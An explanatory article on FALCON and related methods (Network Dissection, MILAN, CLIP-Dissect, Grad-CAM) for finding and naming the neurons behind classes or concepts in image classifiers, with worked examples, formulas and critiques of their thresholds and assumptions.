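# FALCON and related methods for finding the neurons behind a class or concept in vision networks

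## What it means to find the neurons behind a class

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "ski resort". Many layers of neurons sit between the picture and the scores, and nobody assigns those neurons a meaning during training. FALCON (Automatic Feature Explanation using Contrasting Concepts) is one of a family of methods that search for the neurons that represent a class or visual concept and name them in ordinary words. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a way to name neurons without a densely labelled dataset.

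### From an image to a class score

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output, and its activation is the value of that coordinate on a given image. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image, each filter produces a grid of values, one for each position. This grid is called a channel and counts as one neuron. Researchers usually average the grid or take its maximum to get a single activation per image.

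The last two layers matter most here. The final layer has one neuron per class, and its activations are the class scores. The penultimate layer, which feeds it, has 512 neurons in ResNet-18, a small and widely used network. Kalibhat and colleagues call these neurons "features" and this layer the final one, because they study networks with the classifying layer removed.

The step from the penultimate layer to the scores is a weighted sum:

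score(c) = w(c,1)·h(1) + w(c,2)·h(2) + … + w(c,K)·h(K) + b(c)

Here h(k) is the activation of penultimate neuron k, w(c,k) is the weight that connects it to class c, and b(c) is a constant. Each class has its own row of weights, so a ResNet-18 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 rows of 512 weights. The product w(c,k)·h(k) is the neuron's contribution to the class score on that image, and the contributions plus the constant add up exactly to the score. The score can't be split this way among neurons in earlier layers, because their outputs pass through further nonlinear steps. For those layers, researchers estimate a neuron's effect from gradients, or switch the neuron off and see what changes.

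The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A neuron therefore changes the relative probability of two classes only to the extent that their weights on it differ.

Naming methods usually target neurons in the penultimate layer because, unlike final-layer neurons, they aren't already labelled with a class. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a neuron-naming paper, also gives a common reason for choosing this layer, which is that its high-level content is more likely to match concepts people recognise.

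### What a neuron responds to, and what the network uses

Finding the neurons behind a class or concept means starting with its name and listing the neurons the network uses for it. This is different from describing a neuron, which means starting with the neuron and finding a word for what it responds to. Researchers and their readers often confuse the two tasks, because a neuron with a good name seems to be one the network uses for whatever the name suggests.

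Two formal definitions of neuron explanations leave out the class weights. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) takes the goal of an explanation to be a human-readable approximation of the function from input image to neuron activation. It calls such explanations input-based and notes that most existing ones are of this kind. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines naming a neuron as an optimisation that chooses, from a concept set, the concept whose presence across a probe dataset best matches the neuron's activations under some similarity measure. Under either definition, two networks with identical layers up to the penultimate one could receive the same names for all their neurons, even if their class weights were entirely different.

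This example assumes that a neuron in the penultimate layer responds to stripes and is correctly named. The numbers below are invented values for one photograph of a zebra.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight for zebra | Contribution to zebra | Weight for tiger | Contribution to tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| upright mane | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
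| grassland | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The stripes neuron is by far the most active of the three but contributes the least to the zebra score. It also adds as much to the tiger score as to the zebra score, so it does nothing to separate the two classes. The grassland neuron does a good deal to separate them, though grassland isn't part of the definition of a zebra. The result would be different with other weights, and the stripes neuron may well be important in a real network, so a neuron's name alone isn't enough to tell how much it matters to a class.

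In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to what they call the activation-magnitude assumption, which is that a larger activation means the concept is more strongly present in the network's processing. They point out that even a negative activation can favour a class. In the weighted sum, a negative activation multiplied by a negative weight makes a positive contribution.

Most methods name a neuron from the images that activate it most strongly. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that this highest range of activation accounts for only a very small percentage of the neuron's causal effect, and that the images behind its lower activations are often very different. A name that accurately describes the top images can therefore miss most of the neuron's effect.

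Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found a neuron that activates on trees and asked whether the match was a spurious correlation or whether the neuron had a causal role. They removed neurons one at a time from a network that classifies scenes and measured how much each removal harmed recognition of each class. The four neurons whose removal did the most harm to "ski resort" were detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. These concepts fit the class, but the removals were needed to show that the network uses the neurons to recognize it.

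A method that starts from a class does not necessarily show which neurons the network uses for that class. Shi and colleagues distinguish "concept-to-mechanism localization" from "mechanism-to-concept description" by the direction of the search. A search from concept to neurons can still look only at activations, for example by listing the neurons that respond most to zebra photographs. Such a list shows only what the neurons respond to. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), sorts methods by the evidence they use instead. Some compare a neuron's activations with a concept, and others intervene on the input or the neuron and measure the effect.

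Mislabeling a neuron can also make claims about how a model uses it misleading. Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays and appears to rely on a neuron for lung opacity, but the neuron actually responds to hospital-specific markings on the film. Even if the model does depend on this neuron, a clinician who trusted the label would be misled.

### One image or a whole class

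An image-level explanation identifies the neurons that contributed most to a single prediction, such as "zebra" for one photograph. A class-level explanation covers the class across many of its images. For a penultimate neuron, the weight w(c,k) is the same for every image, so the neuron's average contribution to a class is that weight times its mean activation over the class's images.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) explains a single prediction by listing the most active concepts, and a class by averaging concept activations over a random subset of the class's images. Its list for the class "caterpillar" includes "a long, green body", but also "a blade of grass" and "a lettuce", presumably because people often photograph caterpillars on leaves. Averaging reveals this kind of pattern, which a single image could not establish.

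A neuron's average contribution to a class is weak evidence of its contribution on any one image, and the reverse is also true. A neuron for car wheels may contribute heavily on side views of a van and nothing on front views, so its mean is accurate for neither. A snow neuron might drive the prediction on one image of a zebra in a wintry zoo but be irrelevant to zebras in general.

Lee and colleagues use the stripes example to describe a class-level method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user collects images with and without stripes, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart in some layer. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "stripes". The user then nudges the activations of every zebra image along that direction and records how often the log-probability of "zebra" goes up. This gives evidence about whether the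 network uses stripes to recognize zebras, but the direction mixes many neurons, so TCAV does not pick out single ones.

FALCON starts with a neuron, or a group of neurons, and looks for words that fit the images that activate it. Only later do Kalibhat and colleagues bring in classes, by multiplying each activation by the weight for the predicted class and listing the words found for the largest contributors. Each result applies to a single image, and they use it mostly to explain misclassifications. This order suits their main subjects, self-supervised networks, which learn from images without class labels and have no class scores until someone trains a linear layer on top.

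### CLIP and Grad-CAM

FALCON and many related methods depend on two existing tools. One scores how well a text fits an image, and the other marks the part of an image that activates a neuron.

The score comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. While an ordinary classifier learns a fixed list of classes, CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a piece of text into vectors in the same space. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, measures how well the picture and text fit. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each training batch of N pairs gives N correct pairings and N² − N wrong ones, and training raises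 the similarity of the correct pairings and lowers that of the wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had about a billion wrong pairings.

CLIP is useful for naming neurons because it can score any phrase against any picture, so nobody has to label the probe images first. The neuron determines which pictures CLIP compares with text, but it has no other effect on the scores. The resulting name therefore describes what those pictures have in common, which can include their backgrounds.

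Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) helps with the background. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it to show which region of an image supports a class, and the computation has four steps:

1. Choose a target, such as the score for "tiger cat", and compute its gradient with respect to every position in every channel of the last convolutional layer.
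2. Average the gradient over positions within each channel, which gives one importance weight per channel.
3. Add up the channels' activation grids, each multiplied by its weight.
4. Set negative values to zero, which leaves only the positions that favour the target.

The result is a coarse heatmap, which the user enlarges to the size of the image. For the older networks AlexNet and VGG, it has 14 by 14 cells. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each cover the matching animal.

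Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM can target any differentiable activation, which includes a single neuron's as well as a class score. Kalibhat and colleagues apply it to neurons, cropping each image to the region that drives the neuron before CLIP compares the crop with text. In networks such as ResNet, each penultimate neuron is the average of one channel in the last convolutional layer. The gradient is therefore zero for every other channel, and the four steps reduce to taking the neuron's own activation grid and removing the negative values. Grad-CAM on a class score mixes all the channels. A crop made for a neuron therefore locates what that neuron responds to and carries no information about any class.

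### Naming neurons from annotated images

Before CLIP, automatic naming needed images that people had labelled for the purpose. The classic example is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which merged five labelled collections into one dataset, Broden. Its labels cover objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, and most are marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, the method sets a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset. It enlarges the activation grid to the size of the image, keeps the region above the threshold, and compares that region with the labelled region for every concept. The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, each summed over the dataset. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and it is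 named after the concept with the highest IoU.

One of their experiments applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, so that each new neuron was a mixture of all the old ones. The following layers can undo a rotation exactly, so the network could still classify just as well, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%. This supports naming the original neurons, since they line up with human concepts far better than arbitrary mixtures do. It also shows that a layer can be equally useful for classification with far fewer nameable neurons.

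Network Dissection can only give a neuron a name that is in Broden, and Bau and colleagues say that the method works only as well as its data. It also scores a concept only on images with labels of the same category. Broden's 47 texture labels come from a separate collection of texture photographs and apply to whole images. A match between the stripes neuron and "striped" would therefore depend entirely on those photographs, and a zebra's flank in one of the object images would not count.

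MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons) replaced the fixed list with free description. Its makers, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, represented each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. They showed such sets for about 20,000 neurons from seven networks to three people each and asked what the regions had in common, which produced some 60,000 descriptions. On these they trained one model to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe image set E with the words d, and another to estimate p(d), the probability of those words for any neuron at all. MILAN then looks for the description with the highest value of

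log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

with λ set to 0.2. The subtraction penalises phrases that would suit almost any neuron, and so favours specific ones. The method can express relations that a one-word label cannot, such as grass near animals as opposed to grass in general. Hernandez and colleagues are careful about its reach, and grant that the regions which activate a neuron do not completely characterise its function in the wider network.

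MILAN still depends on its training descriptions. For a neuron that responds to brass instruments, among other things, it produced "noodle dishes". *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron descriptions, also attributes MILAN's limits on other tasks to its hand-collected dataset. Kalibhat and colleagues criticize both methods because expert annotation is expensive and the explanations may not carry over to other data. FALCON takes its words from LAION-400m, a very large collection of captioned images, and uses CLIP for the matching. It still depends on human-written text, but from a much broader source. Kalibhat and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may have learned nothing about the images some networks handle. For chest X-rays, they suggest a medical counterpart of CLIP with a vocabulary from radiology reports.

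## How FALCON picks features and names them

For each neuron, FALCON checks whether the neuron is strongly active on enough images. If so, it crops those images to the active region, finds captions that fit the crops, and keeps the words that recur. It then removes words that also fit similar images on which the neuron has low activation.

### Choosing the images

Kalibhat and colleagues use ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs as the probe dataset. The network turns each photograph into a vector of penultimate-layer activations, which FALCON divides by its length, so that the squares of the activations on any image add up to 1. The highly activating images for neuron i are then

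T(i) = { images j for which h(j,i) > α }

where h(j,i) is the normalised activation of neuron i on image j. The threshold α is the same for every neuron in the layer:

α = mean(H) + 16 · std(H)

H is the full table of normalised activations, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron.

*Interpreting Visual Representations and Mitigating their Failures* (Kalibhat, 2024), a dissertation that includes the FALCON work, plots the activations of several self-supervised networks. Nearly all of them are at or close to zero, and a few are large. If activations followed a bell curve instead, none would lie 16 standard deviations above the mean.

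The threshold α is still high. It is 0.34 for a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, so a neuron exceeds α only on images where it supplies more than 0.34², or about 12%, of the squared length. If all 2,048 neurons in the layer contributed equally, each would supply about 0.05%.

FALCON also requires a neuron to have more than 10 highly activating images before naming it, because words shared by only a few images might be a coincidence. These two conditions are the selection rule for single neurons, and neither refers to a class, a concept or a class weight.

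A neuron that barely passes FALCON's selection is named from 11 images, or 0.02% of the probe dataset. Oikarinen and Weng's objection that a neuron's highest activations account for little of its effect therefore applies especially to FALCON. They describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as one weight times "dog" plus another times "pet", and fit the sum to the whole range of activations. FALCON can also give a neuron several words, but they all come from the same highly activating images.

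### From crops to words

The naming procedure has five steps:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for the neuron on each highly activating image, and crop the image to the region where the heatmap is strongest.
2. Convert each crop into a CLIP vector and compare it with the CLIP vectors of the captions in LAION-400m. Keep the five captions with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Extract the nouns, noun phrases, verbs and adjectives from these captions. Drop stop words, anything that contains digits or special characters, and words such as "photo", "picture" and "background".
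4. Give each remaining word a Word Score.
5. Keep the words that score above 0.08.

The second step retrieves existing captions instead of writing new ones. Kalibhat and colleagues prefer this to a captioning model because users can change the caption collection without retraining anything, and because every caption comes with a similarity score. The caption vectors are also the same for every neuron, so they only need to be computed once, and LAION already provides them.

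The Word Score of a word w is

Word Score(w) = (1/|T|) · Σ over images q of max over captions p of C(q,p,w)

Here |T| is the number of highly activating images. C(q,p,w) is the cosine similarity between crop q and its caption p if the caption contains w, and 0 if it doesn't. Each image therefore contributes the highest similarity among its captions that contain w, and FALCON averages these values over all the images.

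Suppose a neuron had only three highly activating images. "Komondor", the name of a Hungarian sheepdog with a corded white coat, occurs in two captions for the first image, with similarities 0.36 and 0.33. It occurs in one caption for the second, with similarity 0.30, and in none for the third. Its Word Score is (0.36 + 0.30 + 0)/3 = 0.22.

The score combines how often a word appears with how well its captions fit their crops, and the cut-off of 0.08 doesn't require a word to appear often. If the similarity between captions and crops is about 0.37, a word passes once it appears for a little over a fifth of the images. For a neuron with 11 images, it must appear for at least three.

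FALCON scores each word in a caption by the whole caption's similarity to the image, not by the word's own similarity. In the caption "komondor puppy from a local breeder", for example, "breeder" would score as high as "komondor". Averaging over images removes many irrelevant words, but not those that often appear in captions with the right word.

Splitting captions into words also loses the relations between them. FALCON could keep both "grass" and "animal" for a neuron that responds to grass near animals, but its output wouldn't show how the two are related. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) makes the related criticism that FALCON draws on an open vocabulary but can't generate a description in natural language as MILAN does.

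### Removing words that similar images share

The highest-scoring words are often too general. FALCON therefore looks for images that resemble the highly activating ones except in how strongly they activate the target neuron, and discards the words that describe these images. This step is why FALCON's full name refers to "contrasting concepts."

Let h(μ) be the average vector of the highly activating images, leaving out neuron i, and let h(j,−i) be the vector of image j with the same neuron left out. The lowly activating images are

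L(i) = { images j for which h(j,i) < ε and h(j,−i) · h(μ) ≥ 0.7 }

The limit ε is the neuron's mean activation over the probe dataset. The first condition selects images on which the neuron's activation is below this mean. The second requires the other neurons, taken together, to respond much as they do to the highly activating images. This similarity is measured with a single dot product over all the other neurons, so an image can differ considerably on a few of them and still qualify. FALCON then captions these images as before, but without cropping them, and deletes the captions' words from the neuron's list.

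Neuron 10 of a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR is the main example that Kalibhat and colleagues give. Its highly activating images show komondors, and the first pass produces six words:

| Word | Word Score | After the contrastive step |
|---|---|---|
| white | 0.37 | discarded |
| dog | 0.30 | discarded |
| shaggy | 0.29 | kept |
| coat | 0.26 | kept |
| komondor | 0.20 | kept |
| corded | 0.16 | kept |

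The lowly activating images yield "dog" and "white", so FALCON removes both words, even though they had the two highest scores. A method that reported only the best-scoring word would have called this a neuron for white things. For neuron 337 of the same network, the lowly activating images show vans and similar vehicles, and the remaining words include "ambulance" and "side".

The step provides evidence that being a white dog is not enough to activate the neuron, since its activation stays low on white dogs of other kinds. But whiteness could still be necessary. FALCON would also drop the word "white" for a neuron that required both a white coat and cords, and only pictures of corded dogs in other colours could show whether the neuron requires white. FALCON's words are best read as describing what distinguishes the highly activating images from similar ones, rather than everything the neuron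 requires.

The second condition can also rule out every image in the probe dataset when a neuron's highly activating images are varied. No normalised vector is longer than 1, so the dot product can't exceed the length of h(μ). An average of vectors that point in different directions is short, and if its length is below 0.7, no image can qualify. FALCON then has no lowly activating images to contrast with and discards no words. The filter is therefore least likely to work on neurons with varied images, which need it most. Kalibhat and colleagues show one pair of neurons for which the search found no lowly activating images, though they don't give the reason.

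### How few neurons pass

Kalibhat and colleagues applied the selection rule to seven versions of ResNet-50, one trained on class labels and six by self-supervised methods. The last column converts their percentages to approximate numbers of neurons out of 2,048.

| Training method | α | Neurons that pass | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.27 | 0.68% | 14 |
| SwaV | 0.31 | 6.00% | 123 |
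| SimSiam | 0.32 | 8.00% | 164 |
| DINO | 0.14 | 16.66% | 341 |
| MoCo | 0.34 | 17.70% | 362 |
| SimCLR | 0.34 | 21.92% | 449 |
| BYOL | 0.24 | 25.63% | 525 |

According to the paper's abstract, individual neurons can explain "less than 20%" of the representation, and the main text gives "roughly 20%" for the neurons that pass. Neither figure matches the table well. SimCLR and BYOL are above 20%, three of the other five networks are at 8% or below, and the average over all seven is about 14%.

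The abstract's claim could still be true, because passing the threshold doesn't make a neuron explainable. Kalibhat and colleagues looked at the images and found that some neurons passed even though their images had nothing visible in common. In DINO's ResNet-50, for example, neuron 188 is strongly active on both mushrooms and water towers. The percentages are therefore upper limits on the share of neurons that FALCON can usefully name by this rule. Kalibhat and colleagues don't count how many of the passing neurons it can't usefully name.

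A neuron that fails may still be meaningful, because the threshold measures how far its activation rises above the rest of the layer. For example, a neuron that responded moderately to every striped object would have a clear meaning but might never reach α. This matters most for the supervised network, where 99% of the neurons fail. Kalibhat found in the dissertation that a score built on strongly activated features was worse at predicting misclassification in supervised networks, and suggested that such features may be mainly a property of self-supervised learning. If so, the 0.68% figure is a sign that FALCON's rule suits supervised classifiers badly, and it doesn't measure how interpretable they are.

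According to *CoSy*, the published code also requires a CLIP similarity above 0.8. The FALCON paper describes this cut-off for groups of neurons but doesn't give its value. With the original settings, a ResNet-18 had 7 explainable neurons in its second layer block, 5 in the third and 15 in the fourth, which has 512 channels.

FALCON's selection rule left too few neurons for the comparison that *CoSy* had planned, which drew 50 at random from each layer. *CoSy* therefore set both thresholds to zero in its main test of FALCON. FALCON's low scores in that test apply to its naming procedure without the selection rule, on neurons that the original method would mostly have left unnamed.

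### Groups of neurons

Kalibhat and colleagues propose using groups of features to remedy low coverage. In their examples from DINO's ResNet-50, neuron 1927 is strongly active on rockets and morel mushrooms, and neuron 763 on fly agaric mushrooms and underwater coral. Neither set of images has an obvious common theme. The images on which both neurons are strongly active show only morels. When neuron 763 is active together with neuron 1007, the images show coral reef patterns instead. Neuron 763 seems to take part in several concepts, and the other neuron active with it narrows down which one is present in an image.

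The algorithm that finds such groups is short, and in words its lines do the following:

1. Start with an empty table of groups.
2. For each probe image, list all the neurons whose activation exceeds α.
3. Treat that list as a group, and record the image under it.
4. When all the images are recorded, go through the groups and drop any that has 10 images or fewer.
5. Compute CLIP image vectors for the images in each remaining group, and average the cosine similarities between them.
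6. Keep the group as interpretable if the average exceeds a second threshold, γ.

FALCON names a group of neurons in nearly the same way as it names a single neuron. The crop is the region where the heatmaps of all the neurons in the group overlap. The lowly activating images must have low activation on every neuron in the group and resemble the highly activating images on all other neurons.

The third step groups images only if exactly the same neurons exceed α on them. An image on which neurons 763 and 1927 exceed α goes into a different group from one on which 763, 1927 and 1007 do, even though both images strongly activate the first pair. Each image belongs to exactly one group, and a concept can be split among several groups that differ by one neuron. Many groups contain only one or two neurons, and the largest contain nine. A single-neuron group includes only images on which no other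 neuron exceeds α.

Kalibhat and colleagues report these totals for ResNet-50:

| Training method | Interpretable groups | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 91 | 183 |
| SwaV | 182 | 417 |
| SimSiam | 249 | 578 |
| MoCo | 271 | 559 |
| BYOL | 281 | 477 |
| SimCLR | 293 | 676 |

The most common words are much the same across the six networks, with "white", "head", "face" and "brown" recurring near the top of the lists. The rarer words differ more, and 39 of the supervised network's 183 words, including "eel" and "weimaraner", appear in none of the other five networks' lists.

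With the same α, grouping can't bring in any neuron that the rule for single neurons excluded. Every neuron in a surviving group exceeds α on all of the group's images, and the group has more than 10 images. Each neuron therefore has more than 10 highly activating images and passes the single-neuron rule. Grouping can only sort these neurons' images into more coherent sets, as it does for neuron 763. This qualifies Kalibhat and colleagues' conclusion that groups can explain a much larger portion of the representation than single neurons can.

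A user has to lower α to include more neurons. Kalibhat and colleagues say a lower threshold is acceptable for groups, and they probably used one for the totals above. Otherwise, the supervised network's 91 interpretable groups would all have to be combinations of about 14 neurons. Readers can't directly compare the number of groups with the percentage of passing neurons, because the paper doesn't give the threshold used for groups.

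#### CLIP's two roles

FALCON uses CLIP similarity to select which groups count as interpretable, then uses CLIP again to supply the captions that name them. These two uses aren't independent, because CLIP tends to match similar captions to images it places close together. The same words then recur, which raises the Word Scores. Kalibhat and colleagues observe that FALCON finds high-scoring concepts for groups, but the selection makes this likely whatever the neurons respond to.

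Relying on CLIP can also make FALCON reject meaningful groups of neurons. Suppose a group responds to objects photographed from slightly below. People might see the pattern at once, but CLIP could place the images far apart because they show different objects, and FALCON would reject the group. FALCON could also wrongly accept a group if CLIP places the images close together because of something the neurons ignore.

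Kalibhat and colleagues mention that another measure, such as LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), could replace CLIP in the selection. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) keep CLIP for selection but replace it for naming. They borrow FALCON's idea that images with high CLIP similarity are more likely to share one concept, and use it to pick a subset of similar images from those that highly activate a neuron. GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, then proposes the concept. They also keep the neuron and drop the stray images, whereas FALCON rejects the neuron or group if its images are too varied. Replacing CLIP in either step would not show that neurons which are active together pick out more coherent images than chance would, and Kalibhat and colleagues include no random groups for comparison.

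The average in the pseudocode also has a small bias. It multiplies the table of CLIP vectors by its own transpose and takes the mean of every entry in the result. The diagonal entries are each image's similarity to itself, which is always 1. For n images whose true mean similarity to one another is s, the computed average is

(1 + (n − 1) · s) / n

With 11 images and s = 0.60, it is (1 + 10 × 0.60)/11, or about 0.64. With 100 images it is 0.604. The increase is largest for the smallest groups, which provide the least evidence. At the cut-off of 0.8 that *CoSy* reports, a group of 11 passes with a true mean just above 0.78, while a group of 100 needs almost 0.80. This will change the result only in borderline cases, and leaving out the diagonal would correct it.

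### From names to a prediction

Once neurons have names, Kalibhat and colleagues use them to explain individual predictions. For an image j with predicted class y, they compute

h(j) ⊙ U(y)

where U(y) is the row of weights for class y in the linear layer trained on top of the network, and ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. Each entry is one neuron's contribution to the score of the predicted class. They take the largest entries and report the words that FALCON found for those neurons.

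They apply this to photographs that a SimCLR network misclassified. One shows a goose that the network labelled "wing", meaning an aircraft wing, and they suggest that the network associates an aircraft-like shape and a sky background with that class. In a photograph of a green mamba, the snake is mostly hidden, and the main contributors relate to trees and branches. Another photograph could fairly be labelled either "cinema" or "theatre curtain", so the supposed mistake reflects ambiguity in the labels more than a fault in the network.

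FALCON uses class weights only in this step, which improves on names alone because it accounts for how the classifier uses each neuron. But the step considers only the predicted class. A "sky" neuron with nearly equal weights for "wing" and "goose" could top the list and, like the stripes neuron in the zebra example, do little or nothing to separate the two classes. To explain why the network predicted one class over the other, the multiplication should use the difference between the two rows of weights, U(wing) − U(goose).

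The words may also fit the photograph poorly. FALCON names a neuron from images that activate it above α, but a neuron with a large weight can be a top contributor at a much lower activation, where it may respond to quite different things. In SimCLR's ResNet-50, nearly four in five neurons don't pass the selection rule on their own, so a large contributor may have no name unless it belongs to a named group. The accounts of the goose and the mamba are plausible hypotheses about what misled the network, but Kalibhat and colleagues didn't test them by changing the image or switching off the neurons.

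### Carrying names to another network

Running FALCON on each new network takes time, so Kalibhat and colleagues tried to carry names over from a network that already had them. They used SimCLR as the source and MoCo as the target. Both networks process the same images, and a linear map Z learns to predict the source activations from the target activations. With one row per image, the training minimises

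‖ H(target) · Z − H(source) ‖

The column of Z for a given SimCLR neuron contains a weight for every MoCo neuron. Kalibhat and colleagues keep the weights that lie more than four standard deviations above the mean, and pass the SimCLR neuron's words to the MoCo neurons that have them. They give seven examples, including these:

| SimCLR neuron | Its words | Matched MoCo neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | shaggy, coat, komondor, corded | 139, 417 |
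| 499 | pineapple, fruit, tropical | 139, 246 |
| 56 | car wheel, tire, hubcap | 418, 511 |
| 280 | stair railing, staircase, banister | 24 |

In each row, the top images for the matched MoCo neurons fit the words. This fit was judged by eye, without a score or a comparison with other MoCo neurons, so it shows that transfer can work but not how often.

MoCo's neuron 139 appears both with komondors and with pineapples, so neither list of words fits it alone, and the transferred name belongs to the combination of neurons. This agrees with what Kalibhat and colleagues found for groups in DINO. However, the linear map adds up the activations of its neurons, so one very active neuron can produce a high prediction while its partner is inactive. A feature group requires all its neurons to be active at once, so a set of neurons found through Z would have to go through the group algorithm to qualify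 as one.

SimCLR and MoCo are also an easy pair, since both are self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet. Kalibhat and colleagues leave harder cases to future work, such as transfer from a network trained on paintings to one trained on sketches.

### Looking up a concept in FALCON's output

FALCON has no procedure for finding the neurons that match a given concept, such as "striped". A user can run the method on a whole layer and search the resulting names, but this search gives an incomplete list, and the neurons it misses aren't random.

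A search for a word misses neurons that fail the threshold, as well as those that pass but have the word removed in the contrastive step. For example, a search for "dog" would miss neuron 10 in SimCLR's ResNet-18, although its highly activating images are all of dogs, because FALCON discarded that word as too general. Broad concepts are the most likely to be removed this way, since they often also apply to similar images that activate the neuron only weakly. A search can also miss a neuron because its name uses a different word, as when someone searches for "striped" and the neuron is named "tabby".

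The search does not rank the neurons it finds by their importance to the concept. A Word Score measures how regularly a word appears in captions for one neuron's highly activating images. It does not account for images that contain the concept but do not activate the neuron, so a neuron that responds to only one kind of striped object can score as high for "striped" as a neuron that responds to all of them.

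For a class, FALCON comes closer to selecting neurons, because the class step ranks them by their contribution. However, it ranks them for one image at a time, and Kalibhat and colleagues don't combine the rankings over a class. A simple extension would be to average each neuron's contribution over all the images of zebras, which would give a list of neurons for "zebra" without needing their names.

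## Choosing neurons by when they are active

The simplest way to choose neurons for a class is to run the class's images through the network, average each neuron's activation over them, and keep the neurons with the highest averages. Shi and colleagues call this rule Act-Values and use it as a baseline for their own method, keeping the top five neurons for each ImageNet class. The rule works in any layer, needs only one pass over the images, and uses neither names nor class weights.

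In the penultimate layer, this ranking is guaranteed to match a ranking by average contribution only if the neurons' weights for the class are nearly equal. In the invented zebra example, this ranking puts the stripes neuron first, even though that neuron contributes the least of the three.

The rule also favours neurons that are active on nearly everything. Suppose neuron A has a mean activation of 2.0 on zebra images and 1.9 on all other images, while neuron B has means of 0.8 and 0.1. Mean activation ranks A above B for zebras, and would rank A highly for most other classes too. A common-sense variant subtracts the mean on other images:

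D(c,k) = mean of h(k) on images of class c − mean of h(k) on other images

A now scores 0.1 and B scores 0.7. The result depends on which other images the user chooses. A stripes neuron stands out for zebras when the other images show horses, but it may drop off the list when they show tigers. Neurons with a wide range of activations also have an advantage, unless the user first divides each neuron's activations by their standard deviation.

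### CLIP-Dissect

Both of these rules need a set of images for every class or concept. CLIP-Dissect avoids this by using CLIP to score how well each word fits each image. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, set out three steps:

1. Convert the probe images and the concept set into CLIP vectors, and take the dot product of every image with every concept. This gives a table with a row for each image and a column for each concept.
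2. Run the same images through the network under study and record each neuron's activation on each image, averaged over positions.
3. Compare the neuron's list of activations with every column of the table, and name the neuron after the column that matches best.

The concept set is usually the 20,000 most common English words, and users can change it by editing a text file.

The third step can use many different measures of similarity. Oikarinen and colleagues later brought 18 measures for evaluating neuron explanations into one framework, drawing on 19 studies. Cosine similarity works badly in CLIP-Dissect, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng prefer a score they call SoftWPMI (a soft form of weighted pointwise mutual information). For neuron k and concept m it is

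score(k,m) = Σ over images i of log(1 + r(i,k) · (p(m|i) − 1)) − λ · log p(m)

Here p(m|i) is the probability CLIP assigns to concept m, out of those in the concept set, for image i. The probability that image i belongs among the neuron's examples is r(i,k), which falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the 100th and is 0 for every other image. The last term, with λ set to 1, penalises concepts that fit the top images of many neurons in the layer. The score has the same form as MILAN's, but CLIP supplies the probabilities, so the method doesn't require training a model on human descriptions.

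The soft membership limits how much one stray image can lower the sum. If a concept doesn't fit the most highly activating image at all, the sum drops by at most 6.2, which is −log(0.002). For the 100th image, it drops by at most 3.5.

CLIP-Dissect records activations over the whole probe dataset, but this score uses only the order of the top 100 images. Two neurons with the same top 100 in the same order get the same name, even if one is ten times as active as the other or they respond differently to the remaining images.

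#### From a concept to its neurons

The scores form a second table, with a row for each neuron and a column for each concept. Oikarinen and Weng read along a row to name a neuron. Shi and colleagues also read down a column, taking the neurons with the highest scores for a target class. These invented scores show the difference:

| Neuron | striped | zebra | grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
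| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Naming each neuron after the best-fitting word in its row gives "zebra", "striped" and "grass". Searching those names for "striped" would find only neuron 2. Ranking the neurons by their scores in the "striped" column puts neuron 1 first and neuron 2 second, so it also finds neuron 1, which fits "striped" well but fits "zebra" better. This avoids one problem with searching FALCON's output.

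For a fixed concept, the penalty term λ · log p(m) is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it can't change their order. A column always has a highest score, even if no neuron in the layer responds to its concept.

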